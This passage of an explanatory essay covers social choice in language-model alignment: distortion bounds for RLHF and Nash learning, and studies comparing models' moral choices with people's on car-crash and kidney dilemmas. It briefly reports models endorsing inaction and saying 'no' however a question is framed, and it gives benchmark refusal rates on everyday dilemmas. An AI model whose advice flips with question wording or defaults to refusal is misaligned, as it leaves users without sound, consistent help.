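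Adding exact duplicates of an answer doesn't affect a maximal lottery, which is an advantage over Borda. But Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies can, however similar they are to the original. Despite its name, a maximal lottery can also give a minority's preferred answer no chance of being picked. If 55 percent of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, it always picks A.

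### How much welfare is lost

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a short proof of an upper bound on the distortion of this approach. The proof uses the margin, which is the chance that a person chooses the first of two answers minus the chance that they choose the second. With η = 5, the margin is at most 2.5u − 0.987v, where u and v are what the first and second answers are worth to that person.

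The two numbers come from the curve that converts differences in value into margins. It is steepest for very small differences, where its slope is 2.5, and flattens to a margin of 0.987 at the largest possible difference, which is 1.

Now compare the maximal lottery with the answer that has the most welfare. No answer beats the lottery on average, so the lottery's average margin is at least zero. Averaging the inequality over everyone then gives

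0 ≤ 2.5 × (welfare of the lottery) − 0.987 × (welfare of the best answer).

The lottery therefore achieves at least 0.987 / 2.5, or 39 percent, of the best possible welfare, and its distortion is at most 2.53. For other values of η, the limit is

(η / 2) × (e<sup>η</sup> + 1) / (e<sup>η</sup> − 1).

This equals 1.08 when η is 1 and 5.0 when η is 10, so the guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent. When people are inconsistent, their choices reveal something about how strong their preferences are, because mild preferences produce more even splits than strong ones. If someone always chooses the answer they value more, their choices don't show how much more they value it.

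Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less distortion if each person makes only one comparison. Some populations with different best answers produce the same comparisons, and a method that does well for one will do badly for another. Their bounds for large η are roughly as follows:

| Method | No limit on drift from the original model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | η / 2 | η / 2 |
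| RLHF | At least η, and at most a multiple of η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or have no limit |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | η / 2 | η / 2 |

The last possibility for RLHF arises when the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. The bounds for RLHF also apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that does not use a separate reward model.

The table gives strong theoretical support for Nash learning, but it describes the worst population anyone could construct, so a method with a worse guarantee could still do better on the disagreements people actually have. Maximising average welfare is also a moral choice. In the second town, it would favour the quarter of people with strong views over the three quarters with mild ones, as averaging fitted scores can.

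### A second comparison from each person

Asking each person twice can reveal some differences that don't show up in a single comparison, including the difference between the two towns. Suppose everyone compares A and B twice, answering afresh each time. In the first town, where everyone is close to indifferent, people give the same answer both times about 50 percent of the time. In the second town, where a quarter of people have strong views, they do so about 70 percent of the time.

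Real people may remember their first answer, and research on this question uses a more general approach. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, that represent each person's values as a set of weights on features. In both, one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each set of weights is.

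A developer could then aim for something other than the highest average. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2. Someone who cares about equality would choose the first, but pooled single comparisons give no basis for that choice.

But Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit on distortion still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons. These methods pool all the comparisons and ignore which ones came from the same person. To benefit from a second comparison from each person, a developer has to record who made each one and use a method that takes this into account.

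Under certain assumptions, asking people to choose the best of three answers reveals much more than asking them to compare two. Response times may also indicate how strongly people prefer an answer, but a slow response could come from someone who was distracted.

### Different answers for different groups

A language model can give different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that uses information about a system's users to choose a separate lottery for each combination of groups they belong to. The groups can overlap, and the method needs only one comparison per person. With enough data, it gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the loss for that group can fall almost to zero.

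The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They used some of the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and kept the rest to measure how well each group did. For the worst-served group, the best single lottery would have been worth 1.28 times as much as the one Nash learning chose. With the new method, the ratio was 1.08.

Coffee is a favourable case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. Moral questions often concern a rule that everyone must share. A language model might please two users by telling one that age should count in kidney allocation and the other that it shouldn't, but a hospital can follow only one rule. A model that adapts its moral answers to each group may also reinforce what people already believe, a risk that Halpern and colleagues raise about personalised models in general.

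### The case for using social choice, and its limits

Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should openly use social choice theory to decide how to combine people's judgements, instead of leaving this to the details of training. They expect this to produce fairer systems that take more people's views into account, more accurate feedback on questions of truth, and wider public acceptance.

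The second benefit depends on the same conditions as Condorcet's arithmetic, so it applies better to facts than to moral disputes. The paper does not directly test the third benefit. Participants in the food-donation project did find the system fairer, but they had helped to build it.

Their argument is more immediately useful for identifying choices that developers have to make in any case: who gives the feedback, what they compare and how to combine their answers. Many developers have recruited people through online work platforms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative group instead, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They also discuss asking people to rank several answers, give ratings or write comments, and letting each person choose the format.

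In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model judges which answers follow them better. This method has the same problem. Someone still has to decide who writes the principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so the example with four answers also applies. A reward model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness can give a higher score to an answer that is worse on both.

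Voting theory may need considerable changes before it fits this setting. Gölz and colleagues note that in 2024 Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig had already called for the study of distortion in language-model training. In an election, the rule only has to rank a known set of candidates. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that reward models must also compare answers outside their training data, so the conditions that theorists impose on voting rules should cover those answers too. They question one standard condition even for the answers that people have compared. This condition requires the reward model to follow the majority on every pair whenever the majorities are consistent, so the model's whole ranking could flip when one group grows from 49 to 51 percent, although a gradual change might be more sensible.

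Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model has to generalise to new prompts and to people who gave no feedback. A good reward model also doesn't guarantee a good language model, because the third stage of training can exaggerate small differences in reward. In the first example, a 55 percent majority led to a 73 percent chance of the language model giving A, and a larger k would have raised that chance further.

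The results about Borda scores, near-copies, unanimity and distortion are theorems about idealised training. Most consider one prompt at a time and a fixed set of answers, and assume the developer finds the best possible fit. The two experiments used real human data but did not train a language model. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted linear formulas to numerical representations of existing statements, and Brodkey and colleagues chose lotteries over four coffees. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a language model on the same people's moral judgements, with near-copies of some answers added to one copy's training data, and see whether the two models' moral answers differ.

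## How language models' moral choices compare with people's

Developers train language models on human comparisons partly so that the models' answers will reflect human judgement. To test this on moral questions, researchers give models dilemmas that people have already answered, such as the Moral Machine's car crashes and the kidney surveys' pairs of patients. The results date quickly because developers keep replacing their models.

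### Moral Machine dilemmas for 52 models

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave the car dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like the website's users, the models broadly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed more from human preferences than the GPT models did. The models also tended to make more uncompromising choices than people.

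A follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Newer models have since replaced them. Each model chose "Case 1" or "Case 2" in 5,000 to 50,000 written dilemmas. The researchers then calculated each model's nine AMCEs, which show how much each attribute changes a group's chance of being spared.

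They measured a model's distance from people by taking the difference between their AMCEs for each of the nine attributes, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. If a model matched people on everything except age, where its AMCE was 0 instead of 0.5, its distance from people would be 0.5.

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 0.6 |
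| Llama 3 and 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.0 |

Larger open models tended to make moral choices closer to people's, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Only the developers of open models publish how many their models have. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters had a median distance of 0.9, compared with 1.2 for open models of all sizes. Proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude also had a median of 0.9.

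Newer versions of a model were not reliably closer to people's choices. The small version of Llama 3.1 was twice as far from them as the small version of Llama 3. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash had an AMCE of −0.7 for sparing pedestrians over passengers, so they saved the passengers about 85 percent of the time. A later version had an AMCE of 0.7 and saved the pedestrians about 85 percent of the time. If a car had relied on this model, a routine update would have reversed most of its choices between passengers and pedestrians. People's AMCE for this attribute was 0.1.

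### What the distance measures

For comparison, a program that flipped a coin in every dilemma would have an AMCE of 0 for every attribute. People's AMCEs are about 0.6 for species and number of characters, 0.5 for age and smaller for the rest, so the program's distance from people would be about 1.1. Roughly half of the open models were no closer to people than this program, and the typical proprietary model was only somewhat closer.

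But the measure also penalises models for being consistent. A program could always save humans, larger groups, the young, the fit, women and people of high status, whatever else differed between the groups. It would take the more popular side on all six attributes, yet its distance from people would be about 1.6, worse than the coin's.

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.6 for species means that people saved the humans in about 80 percent of dilemmas. A program that saves them every time has an AMCE of 1. To have a distance of 0 from people's preferences, a model must give the minority's answer as often as people do. Much of GPT-4's distance came from exaggerating human preferences. Its AMCEs for species and number were above 0.9, so it saved the humans, or the larger group, more than 95 percent of the time.

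The distance does not show whether a model reverses a human preference or only exaggerates it, which someone choosing a model for a car would want to know. The separate AMCEs from bin Ahmad and Takemoto do show this. For example, GPT-4 slightly preferred overweight characters to fit ones, whereas people preferred fit ones.

### Labels and wording

These tests assume that a model's answers depend on the people in the dilemma, not on how the options are labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld.

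Such a bias can make a model's choices look more like people's. Suppose a model picks Case 1 in 40 percent of dilemmas regardless of who is in it, and saves the humans over the pets in the rest. If the humans are equally likely to be in either case, the model saves them 80 percent of the time. Its AMCE for species is then 0.6, the same as people's, although 40 percent of its choices did not depend on who would be saved.

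Oh and Demberg's conclusion seems right for small differences between models, such as distances of 0.9 and 1.0, but it may be too sweeping for the strongest preferences. If the researchers randomise which group comes first, a preference for one label can only move AMCEs towards zero, so it can't explain an AMCE above 0.9.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto cite research in which models' moral biases varied between languages, so testing a model on a dilemma in English may not show how it will answer the same dilemma in another language.

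### A bias towards doing nothing

Changing the wording of a question can also show whether a model tends towards one kind of answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models either to advise someone facing a realistic dilemma or to answer as a research participant would. In the first study, they compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people representative of the US population. An earlier version of the paper lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which newer models have since replaced.

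In some dilemmas, which set self-interest against the greater good, the models were more altruistic than people. In others, breaking a moral rule would produce better results overall. People often prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting, a tendency called omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than the participants there, and usually endorsed inaction.

A second study by Cheung and colleagues, with 490 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not share. In an invented example, someone who knows that a colleague has falsified a safety record could ask either "Should I report my colleague?" or "Should I stay silent?" A model that answers "no" to both recommends silence in the first case and reporting in the second.

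If every question asks whether to act, a model that tends to say "no" will also seem to prefer inaction. Researchers can separate the two biases by asking about the same choice twice, once as whether to act and once as whether to refrain from acting.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more naturalistic cases where the human participants showed neither. This is a more serious problem than consistent disagreement with the public, which a designer can defend, because it is hard to justify advice that depends on which way round the user asks the question.

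### Kidney patients with and without dependants

Surveys about who should get a kidney make it easier to see where models and people disagree, because the patients differ in only a few attributes. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues tested nine models on 14 pairs of patients from a survey by McElfresh and colleagues. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their developers have all since released newer models.

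Each model answered the 14 questions 60 times. Within each run, its earlier answers were available to it, much as a person taking the survey could remember theirs. In nine of the questions, the two patients differed in only one attribute (age, drinking or number of dependants), while the other five required a trade-off.

The models generally agreed with most people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed over dependants. When two patients differed only in their number of dependants, people favoured the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. In one pair, it chose the patient with one dependant over the patient with two in 92 percent of runs.

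GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models favoured patients with more dependants when everything else was equal, but chose differently from people when the patients also differed in age or drinking. GPT-4o always chose an 18-year-old with no dependants over a 32-year-old with two. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking about what happens to the patient's family, which seems to affect some models' choices less.

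Some of these preferences depended on the order in which patients or questions were presented. Describing patient B before patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice in 5 of the 14 pairs, and reordering the questions changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 6. Nearly all of the changes involved patients with different numbers of dependants. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices stayed the same throughout. If a model's choice depends on which patient is described first, comparing its view on dependants with people's makes little sense.

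The researchers also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Six of the nine models reversed their choices in the same two pairs when the temperature changed from 1 to either 0 or 2. Randomness alone doesn't easily explain why these choices would be the same at 0 and 2 but different at 1, so something else may have differed between the runs.

### One attribute above all others

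Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models the 28 comparisons from Freedman and colleagues' survey, which involved eight patients who differed in age, drinking and past cancer. Every model agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two, but many ranked the middle four differently. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse.

Some models nearly always decided by a single attribute. The two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible. They usually favoured the young but might still choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

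A model can therefore agree with people about each attribute separately and still make different choices when the attributes conflict. The priorities of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also depended on the set-up. Both put drinking ahead of age when all the questions came in one conversation, but put age first when each question came in a new conversation.

On the controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where people were divided, most models often chose the less popular patient, though they agreed with people when more than 90 percent chose the same patient. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. Many models also did not let dependants or drinking habits outweigh a patient's serious crimes, although people were willing to.

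*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reports a similar pattern in other dilemmas. Models tended to agree with people in clear cases. In ambiguous ones, most models were uncertain, but a few large proprietary models shared clear preferences. High average agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle hard cases as people would, especially if most of the test cases are easy.

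### Whether a model should disagree with itself

Across the 14 pairs of kidney patients, 17.3 percent of human answers were for the patient most people rejected. The share of answers that differed from a model's own usual choice ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.3 to 6.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures measure how much each model's answers varied, not how well they matched people's.

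Dickerson and colleagues see the models' lack of variety as a form of misalignment. They defend comparing one model with many people by pointing out that, in practice, many users will put questions to the same system. They therefore think the system's answers should reflect how the public is divided.

Repeated answers from one model are better compared with repeated answers from one person. People in Boerstler and colleagues' study departed from their own usual answer about 1 percent of the time on easy pairs and around 10 to 14 percent of the time on pairs that divided people. The models' rates of 0.2 to 6.2 percent are not unusual by comparison, and the models behave more like one fairly consistent person than like a population.

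It also isn't clear that a system making decisions should copy the public's disagreements. A system that reproduced the 54 to 6 vote in McElfresh and colleagues' survey would give the kidney to the less popular patient in one in ten identical cases. This amounts to random dictatorship, which treats identical patients differently.

The argument for variety is stronger when the model gives advice and people make the decisions. If 1,000 doctors each ask a different colleague about a difficult case, they will hear both sides between them, but if they all ask the same model, nearly all of them may hear the same side. Any mistake the model makes will also reach all of them, whereas the colleagues' separate mistakes might partly cancel out.

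Random answers would not help individual doctors much, though, since each doctor would still hear only one side. An answer showing that most people choose patient A but about one in six choose patient B would be more useful. Dickerson and colleagues similarly recommend that systems show several plausible recommendations and how common each one is.

A model could choose patient A all 60 times it is asked and still estimate accurately how many people would choose B, so repeating the question doesn't test whether it can make such estimates. Researchers could ask models for these estimates directly and compare them with the survey results.

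### Coin flips and fine-tuning

In McElfresh and colleagues' survey, people flipped the coin in about 30 percent of their answers, but most of the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it more than any other model, but still much less often than people. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". This changed how often a few models declined to choose, but declining remained rare.

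The researchers then tried to make four smaller open models more like people by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new examples. They used 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, or 3,960 in total, and tested whether the models could predict each person's next 10 decisions. They did this separately for two surveys, one that required a choice and one that offered a coin flip. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

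| Model | Choice required: before | After | Coin allowed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 | – | 64 |
| Small neural network | – | 77 | – | 67 |

Fine-tuning made every model more accurate and brought the models' treatment of drinking and dependants closer to people's. The best language model only matched a decision tree and a small neural network trained only on the same decisions. Broad knowledge of the world does not seem to help much when three numbers describe each patient.

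None of the models could have come close to 100 percent accuracy, because they had no information about whose decision they were predicting. If about 17 percent of people take the less popular side of a typical pair, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will be right about 83 percent of the time. That is the upper limit, so 77 percent is a good result.

Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60 percent of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. If people flip in 30 percent of cases and a model flips at random, about 70 percent of its flips will be wrong. So the models seem to have learned that people sometimes hesitate, but little about which cases make them hesitate.

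In a separate test, the researchers showed larger models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's other 20. The examples hardly helped. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 57 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58 to 64 percent. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions got 82 percent right. If a system uses models to vote on people's behalf, simple models fitted to each person therefore seem a better choice than these language models given the person's past answers.

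### Differences between developers

Models from different developers cannot all match the public if they disagree with one another. Anthropic researchers compared twelve leading models from several developers on scenarios that required trading one value off against another. They found many cases in which the models behaved differently.

Philosophy Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Benedict Brady, tests more recent models than the car and kidney studies, though their developers have since released newer ones. It consists of 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. It classifies answers as more deontological (following duties such as honesty) or more consequentialist (aiming for the best outcome).

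Claude models were the most deontological, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24 percent of requests that would have broken a deontological principle. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models and carried out requests that others refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes but mostly avoided moral language and relied heavily on what the user wanted.

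Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach most when instructed to reason in a deontological or consequentialist way. A company that builds a product on such a model can write these instructions, so the model's moral choices may depend on that company as well as on the model's developer.

These results compare models with one another, not with people. Three models, Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers by majority vote. Each was made by a developer whose models the benchmark tests, while xAI, which makes Grok, had no model among the judges. The same label can also describe different things, since a model that does whatever users ask may count as consequentialist without having weighed any consequences.

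Some of the differences are deliberate. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic says the model's standards of honesty should be substantially higher than those in typical human ethics. A test that scores models by their similarity to people would give Claude a lower score for meeting this standard. Before using such a test, a developer has to decide which questions a model should resemble the public on and which it should do better on.

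### Guessing who wrote a moral judgement

People may also judge a moral opinion differently when they think a machine wrote it. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected yes-or-no answers and written reasons for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two old versions of GPT-3.5 (davinci-002 and davinci-003). Some scenarios had no moral content. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley, or personal ones, such as pushing someone off a footbridge.

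Like people, both models more often approved of sacrificing someone in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones, but the difference was much larger for the models, especially davinci-003. Neither model was more willing than people to sacrifice one person for the greater good, and davinci-003 was less willing in personal dilemmas.

New participants then read the answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the decision and with the reasons. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64 percent of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71 percent of the time when they came from the more advanced davinci-003, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

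Readers agreed more with human answers in the scenarios without moral content and more with AI answers in personal dilemmas, though the preference for AI answers was statistically significant only for davinci-003. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may prefer careful reasoning when the stakes are high. But davinci-003 was less willing than people to approve of the harmful act, so readers may instead have agreed with its refusals. The agreement score averages agreement with the decision and with the reasons, so it can't separate these explanations.

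The pattern was different when the researchers sorted answers by who readers thought had written them. Readers agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI in all three types of scenario, whoever had actually written them. In an earlier version of the study, *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) reported that this bias remained after they shortened davinci-002's answers and added typing errors to make them look more human.

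This could mean that people reject a judgement because they think a machine made it, or that they attribute judgements they dislike to machines. Garcia and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced readers' guesses about the author but had no direct link with agreement. Readers also tended to disagree with answers that weighed costs against benefits, perhaps because they expected an AI to reason that way. But the researchers did not control what readers believed about the author, so the second explanation remains possible. To find out which comes first, researchers could randomly label the same answers "human" or "AI" and see whether the label changes how many people agree.

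If the first explanation is right, people would accept a language model's moral judgements less often than a person's, even if the judgements were identical. This would matter to a hospital or charity that wanted the public to accept its AI system.

### More blame for a driverless car

Machines may be judged more harshly than people for what they do, as well as for what they say. Earlier studies found that people blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same harm. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share this bias.

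In one of those earlier studies, 325 Chinese participants read about a partly automated car that had killed a pedestrian. Some read that the human driver had caused the crash, and others that the automated system had. Participants rated how much to blame the responsible party from 1 to 10. Chu and colleagues gave the same task to the two GPT models in Chinese. They ran about 90 separate conversations for each version of the crash, mostly in the summer of 2023.

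| Average blame | Human driver | Automated system and its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.42 | 7.92 |
| GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 |

GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. GPT-4's gap was 0.71 points, compared with 0.50 for people. The usual statistical measure, which divides each gap by how much the answers vary, gives 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for people. Most of this larger contrast arises because GPT-4 gave nearly the same rating every time, as the kidney models did with their choices, and not because it was far more biased against machines.

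The question about the automated system also mentioned its manufacturer, while the one about the human driver mentioned only the driver. Some of the extra blame may therefore have been for a company that sold a faulty product, rather than a sign of prejudice against machines.

A second study used English scenarios that had earlier been given to Americans, including crashes caused by a falling tree. GPT-4 again judged the machine's actions more harshly than identical actions by a human driver, although neither driver had made a mistake. The models' training data might have included these earlier studies or similar ones, so the researchers wrote a new crash scenario for the third study. This time both GPT models and a new group of people judged the machine more harshly, which makes it less likely that the models were only repeating published results.

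Chu and colleagues think the bias may have different causes in people and in models. In the Chinese study, people reported stronger negative feelings about the crash caused by the machine, which may have led them to blame it more. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings when asked about its negative feelings, but in some conversations the models replied that they have no genuine emotions. The models may have learned the bias from text written by people who do have emotions.

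The researchers also question whether this is a bias. People may reasonably be wary of an unfamiliar technology or expect a machine to drive better than a person. Harsh criticism could also push manufacturers to make their cars safer.

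## Whether public judgement can justify a machine's choice

A patient who misses out on a kidney because a computer counted votes could reasonably ask why other people's opinions should decide who gets it. One possible answer is that the votes are evidence, since the majority is probably right about which patient should have the kidney. Another is that people disagree about such cases, someone has to decide, and a vote is a fair way to decide even when the majority is wrong.

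In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) calls these the wise crowd and procedural justifications. He adds a third, abstention, for designers who turn to public opinion because they would rather not make moral choices themselves.

### Votes as evidence

The mathematical case for treating votes as evidence is Condorcet's jury theorem. If three voters each find the right answer 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three are right 21.6 percent of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, more often than any one of them, and its accuracy rises as more such voters are added.

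| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With 101 voters, an average of 60.6 are right, and the standard deviation is 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer voters are right. That is about two standard deviations below the average, so it happens about 2 percent of the time.

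The conclusion of Condorcet's jury theorem can fail when voters share a prejudice, even if each voter is right more often than not. Suppose half of all cases involve a homeless patient, and prejudice reduces each voter's chance of being right in those cases to 40 percent. In the other half, each voter is right 80 percent of the time, which makes 60 percent overall. A majority of 101 voters would be right almost every time in the ordinary cases but only about 2 percent of the time in the cases with a homeless patient. That is about 51 percent overall, which is worse than following one voter chosen at random.

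Noothigattu and colleagues accept that Moral Machine users may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believe that much of this noise cancels out when their program combines its models of individual users. This is plausible for careless clicks, but less so for the preference for executives over homeless people, which remained after millions of answers. When users later set a slider for social status, the most common setting was equal treatment, so many of them may regard that preference as a mistake.

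Nobody can check how often voters are right on moral questions, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. Baum points out that the public's own views cannot be the standard, since using the majority's judgement to prove the majority right would be circular. The standard has to come from some other moral view. But a designer who already had a moral view reliable enough to assess voters' answers might not need to consult them.

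A designer who treats votes as evidence of the right answer may also build a different system from one who treats voting as a fair procedure. Suppose one voter is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote among the three is right only 79 percent of the time, so a designer who wants the right answer should follow the first voter alone. That would be hard to accept for a designer who wants a fair procedure, because one person would make every decision. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues asked whether the democratic norm of equal votes should apply to feedback for AI systems.

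### Votes as a fair procedure

The procedural defence rests on the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It doesn't claim that the voters are right, so the lack of known correct answers doesn't weaken it. Baum cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who argued in 2004 that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else on how an AI system should behave.

The fairness of a vote depends partly on how the designer collected it. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the Moral Machine was originally meant to help understand how people make decisions, and their own project began when they realised they could also use the data to automate decisions. Users of the website chose what a self-driving car should do, but they were not voting on how real cars would behave. Someone who played it as a game could fairly object if a manufacturer later counted their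 clicks as votes. The voters in the Pittsburgh food-donation project, by contrast, knew how their answers would be used.

If votes are evidence, it matters much less whether people knew how others would use their answers, since an answer can be informative either way. A fair procedure also has to include the right people and treat the losing side decently, and a simple majority vote may fail a permanent minority.

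In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik draw a related distinction between moral aggregation, which combines values or deals with uncertainty about them, and social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. For example, a hospital committee might be 60 percent confident that age should count in kidney allocation, in which case it should look for better arguments. Or it might have no view of its own and serve a public that is split 60 to 40. It would then also owe something to the 40 percent, even if no further argument would change anyone's mind.

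### From what people prefer to what is right

Both defences face an old objection, usually traced to the philosopher David Hume, that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be. For example, a finding that 70 percent of people would save the younger patient does not by itself show that the younger patient ought to be saved. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques (2019) applies this objection to the Moral Machine in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, arguing that what people say they prefer is not obviously relevant to what they should prefer.

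Hubert Etienne, another philosopher, goes further. The abstract of his University of Oxford talk, *When AI ethics goes astray*, describes the whole approach as deeply incompatible with a moral investigation and computational social choice as a great danger to democracies. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of one of his papers, he also argues that the method and results are unreliable, and that machines making such decisions will harm society rather than benefit it.

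Supporters of voting can answer Hume's objection by stating their argument in full:

1. Most people would save the younger patient.
2. When the law is silent and reasonable people disagree, a hospital ought to follow a fair vote.
3. So the hospital ought to save the younger patient.

The second step is a moral claim, so the argument does not derive a moral conclusion from a survey alone. But no survey can establish that claim, and its defenders have to say when it applies. Noothigattu and colleagues give a narrow answer for cars, intending their program only as a last resort after engineering and the law. They also hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only for cases those principles do not decide.

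This restriction makes the proposal much easier to accept, because the vote cannot override a law or excuse bad brakes. It also leaves the vote less to decide, since the laws, the engineering and the added principles then settle most of the moral questions. Etienne's warning about democracy seems strongest against a system that replaces public decisions instead of handling only the cases they don't cover. Officials with a permanent model of public opinion might see less need to consult the public again.

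A more modest option is to let surveys inform policy without deciding it. A hospital committee could learn from a survey that it had overlooked patients' dependants, or that many people would oppose a planned rule, and then give its reasons for adopting or rejecting the public's view. Awad and colleagues used the Moral Machine results similarly. They warned governments to expect a backlash but did not tell them to follow the users' judgements. This approach avoids the objection from Hume, because someone still has to argue for the rule, but it also lets a committee ignore any result it dislikes.

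Philosophers can also work on the dilemmas without a survey. Keeling, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, uses "moral design problem" for the question of which values a driverless car's software should reflect. One approach he describes is to ask what morality requires in trolley cases. This assumes that trolley cases are a good guide to driving, which several critics deny.

### One crash or a policy for every crash

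Jaques thinks the deepest fault of the Moral Machine is that it asks about single crashes, while a car's software applies the same rule to all of them. In her words, an algorithm is a policy, not a person. Suppose 75 percent of people would save a child over an elderly person in each dilemma of a certain kind. If cars follow the majority, the elderly person dies every time, although a quarter of the public would have saved them.

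She tests several rules by imagining a world in which every car follows them:

- **Cars protect children at the expense of elderly people.** In a supermarket car park, children could run about safely while cars swerved towards the old. Elderly people would lose access to public places.
- **Cars avoid people in the road even if they have to swerve onto the pavement.** Everyone would then be safer walking in the road.
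- **Cars avoid only pedestrians who are crossing legally.** This amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking.

The car park example is exaggerated, since a slow car with working brakes can stop for both the child and the pensioner. But the policy would still give elderly people less protection than everyone else wherever they walked, which would be hard to justify to them however rare the crashes were.

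Thinking about policies also brings in options that the Moral Machine leaves out. Jaques suggests barriers, better crossings and clear lines of sight, so that fewer cars meet a pedestrian they can't avoid. For the remaining cases, she thinks a rule involving chance may be right, because it seems unfair to legislate winners and losers when so much depends on luck.

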